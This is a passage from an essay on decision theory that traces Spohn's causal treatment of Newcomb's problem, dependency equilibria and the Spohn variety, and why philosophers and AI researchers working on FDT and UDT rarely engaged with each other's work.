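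The two products are always equal, however, so the conflict comes from the added assumption of independence, not from how the probability is written. A two-boxer can accept that the choice and the forecast are correlated and deny only that the choice influences the forecast, since a common cause could explain the correlation. Eells and Spohn had each added such a cause to the graph, but they disagree about what it is. Li and Zenker don't engage with Spohn's argument, because their graphs contain the choice, the forecast and the result but no separate variable for the decision. They do agree with him that the original story gives too little detail about how the predictor succeeds.

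*The philosopher's paradox*, a paper in the journal *Theoria*, lists several earlier defences of one-boxing, going back to 1972, but treats only Spohn's reasoning as directly relevant to its own argument.

Schwarz raises a moral objection to one-boxing that he thinks applies to Spohn's theory as well as to EDT. Suppose people morally ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences, and the player's winnings will go to a good charity. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes gives the charity $1,000 more, so she knows she ought to take both. If one-boxing is the rational choice, a morally perfect player is irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. Schwarz thinks a decision theory shouldn't have this result.

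Spohn could answer that the player's decision has consequences too, and that deciding to take one box is best if that decision causes the million to be in the box. But once she has decided and the million is there, taking both boxes would still give the charity an extra $1,000. His answer therefore depends on whether he has a good reason to evaluate the decision instead of the act.

### LessWrong readers discover Spohn

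One LessWrong reader who was referred to Spohn's paper hoped it wouldn't be "a case of changing CDT and calling the result CDT". After eight pages, the reader was impressed by its clarity and expected it to lead to something one could reasonably classify as a form of CDT. The worry still has some force, because most causal theorists evaluate the act.

Another reader found the paper extremely impressive, thought Spohn had reached most of the insights behind logical and functional decision theories years before LessWrong existed, and was astounded never to have heard of him. A third searched the site and found that Luke Muehlhauser had made the comparison there eleven years earlier. Muehlhauser thought Spohn had already discovered Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory as a variant of CDT, because both men add nodes for the agent's decision process to a causal graph and choose the best value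 for those nodes. The theories are similar in this way, but Yudkowsky's node represents a computation that can run in many places, while Spohn's represents one person's state of mind.

The readers also argued about whether people can decide in advance at all. One objected that Spohn assumes they can but doesn't argue for it. On this reader's view, a past commitment is like advice from a close friend. You still have to decide whether to take it when the time comes, so somebody who swears to do the dishes tomorrow may well not do them.

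Another replied that committing in advance is trivially possible and sketched a program to prove it. Before making a choice, the program checks whether it has already stored a decision for that situation. If it has, it carries out that decision, and otherwise it applies its usual decision theory. The objector answered that an AI might be able to do this, but that the objection was about human beings.

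Another reader, a long-distance cyclist, gave an example of keeping a commitment. He had decided to ride 100 miles, and when he got tired he rested until his determination could overcome his fatigue. The objector thought the cyclist had made the final decision only at that stop. The cyclist also argued that the toxin puzzle is inconsistent, because a reliable scanner requires something at midnight that settles whether you will drink, while the argument against drinking assumes that nothing has settled it. Kavka could reply that the scanner only has to detect an intention, which people sometimes abandon. But this reply is weaker against Spohn, who thinks you haven't formed the intention if you expect to reconsider it.

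### Dependency equilibria among mathematicians

Mathematicians have taken up Spohn's dependency equilibria separately from his argument about Newcomb's problem. The definition compares conditional payoffs, which are fractions, and clearing the fractions leaves polynomial equations. In Ann and Bob's prisoner's dilemma, let *c* be the probability that both cooperate, *d* the probability that both defect and *m* the probability of each mixed outcome, all above zero. Each player must then expect the same payoff from both acts:

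2*c* / (*c* + *m*) = (3*m* + *d*) / (*m* + *d*)

Multiplying out gives *cd* = *mc* + 3*m*² + *md*. The earlier example, with *c* and *d* at 37.5% and *m* at 12.5%, satisfies this equation, since both sides are about 0.141. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so the solutions form a curve.

Portakal and Sturmfels studied the geometry of such solutions in 2022. They called the set defined by the equations the Spohn variety, a variety being the set of solutions to a system of polynomial equations. Further mathematical work followed in 2024 and 2025. This work can describe which equilibria a game has and what the players would get in them, but it doesn't address the philosophical difficulty of explaining why Ann should expect Bob's choice to vary with hers.

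Researchers on "evidential cooperation in large worlds" have also used dependency equilibria. They study agents who are too far apart to affect each other but whose choices may be correlated. They have proved that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium. This solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Ann and Bob would otherwise both defect, the solution is for both to cooperate. Under Spohn's own rule, however, agents this far apart should defect.

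*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper on multi-agent learning, also uses dependency equilibria. Its agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, so an agent can treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. This is again closer to evidential reasoning than to Spohn's causal argument.

### Why there was so little exchange

Publication is part of the explanation, as the people involved have said. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and didn't relate its ideas properly to the existing literature.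 He had separate reasons for thinking that FDT is false.

Levinstein and Soares had more success with *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT and cites Meacham and Spohn. They presented it at a workshop on formal epistemology in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* later published it.

UDT has no comparable paper. Dai says this is partly because he dislikes writing for academic journals, and partly because neither he nor anyone else has found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in an interview that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the precision philosophers expect from work on CDT and EDT, so it was unclear whether they amounted to a genuine alternative.

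This helps to explain why philosophers ignored UDT, but not why AI researchers overlooked philosophers who had published in well-known journals. Spohn is German, and one LessWrong reader suggested that a language barrier had kept him obscure, but he wrote the relevant papers in English. Different vocabulary may have mattered more. Meacham writes about binding and ur-priors, while AI researchers write about precommitment and updatelessness, so someone searching for one set of terms could easily miss work that used the other. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it is less plausible for Spohn, who uses the same kind of causal graph as Yudkowsky.

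The two groups were also often asking different questions. Oesterheld notes that the best theory for an AI might differ from the right theory of rational choice, and that the philosophical literature is about the latter. In the thread about UDT, the commenter distinguished whether updatelessness is rationally compelling, whether we should build updateless AIs and whether advanced AIs would commit themselves to it, and expected the answers to differ. Dai partly agreed. He considers it an open puzzle whether a person should pay in Counterfactual Mugging, but he is more confident that we should build AIs that pay. A philosopher who wants to know what she should do can therefore find his theory unpersuasive without disagreeing with him about how to design AIs. It is reasonable to infer that this difference reduced contact between the groups, but it remains an inference.

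Some philosophers may have considered such ideas and rejected them. McClennen's resolute choice has its own section in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introduction to dynamic choice, so it is not obscure. The commenter had the impression that most philosophers think it irrational or doubt that it makes sense, at least as a rule based on a person's preferences. Dai was surprised that so few academics shared his intuitions, which didn't seem unusual to him outside academia.

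He said that he and others on LessWrong were excited at first because UDT and FDT seemed to solve many problems at once, but they then kept finding new problems with no clear solution. He now regards UDT more as a promising research direction than as a good decision theory. He wondered whether philosophers had been unimpressed because they foresaw these problems, and asked whether the same problems puzzled them. The commenter thought they didn't, but wasn't sure of having understood the problems.
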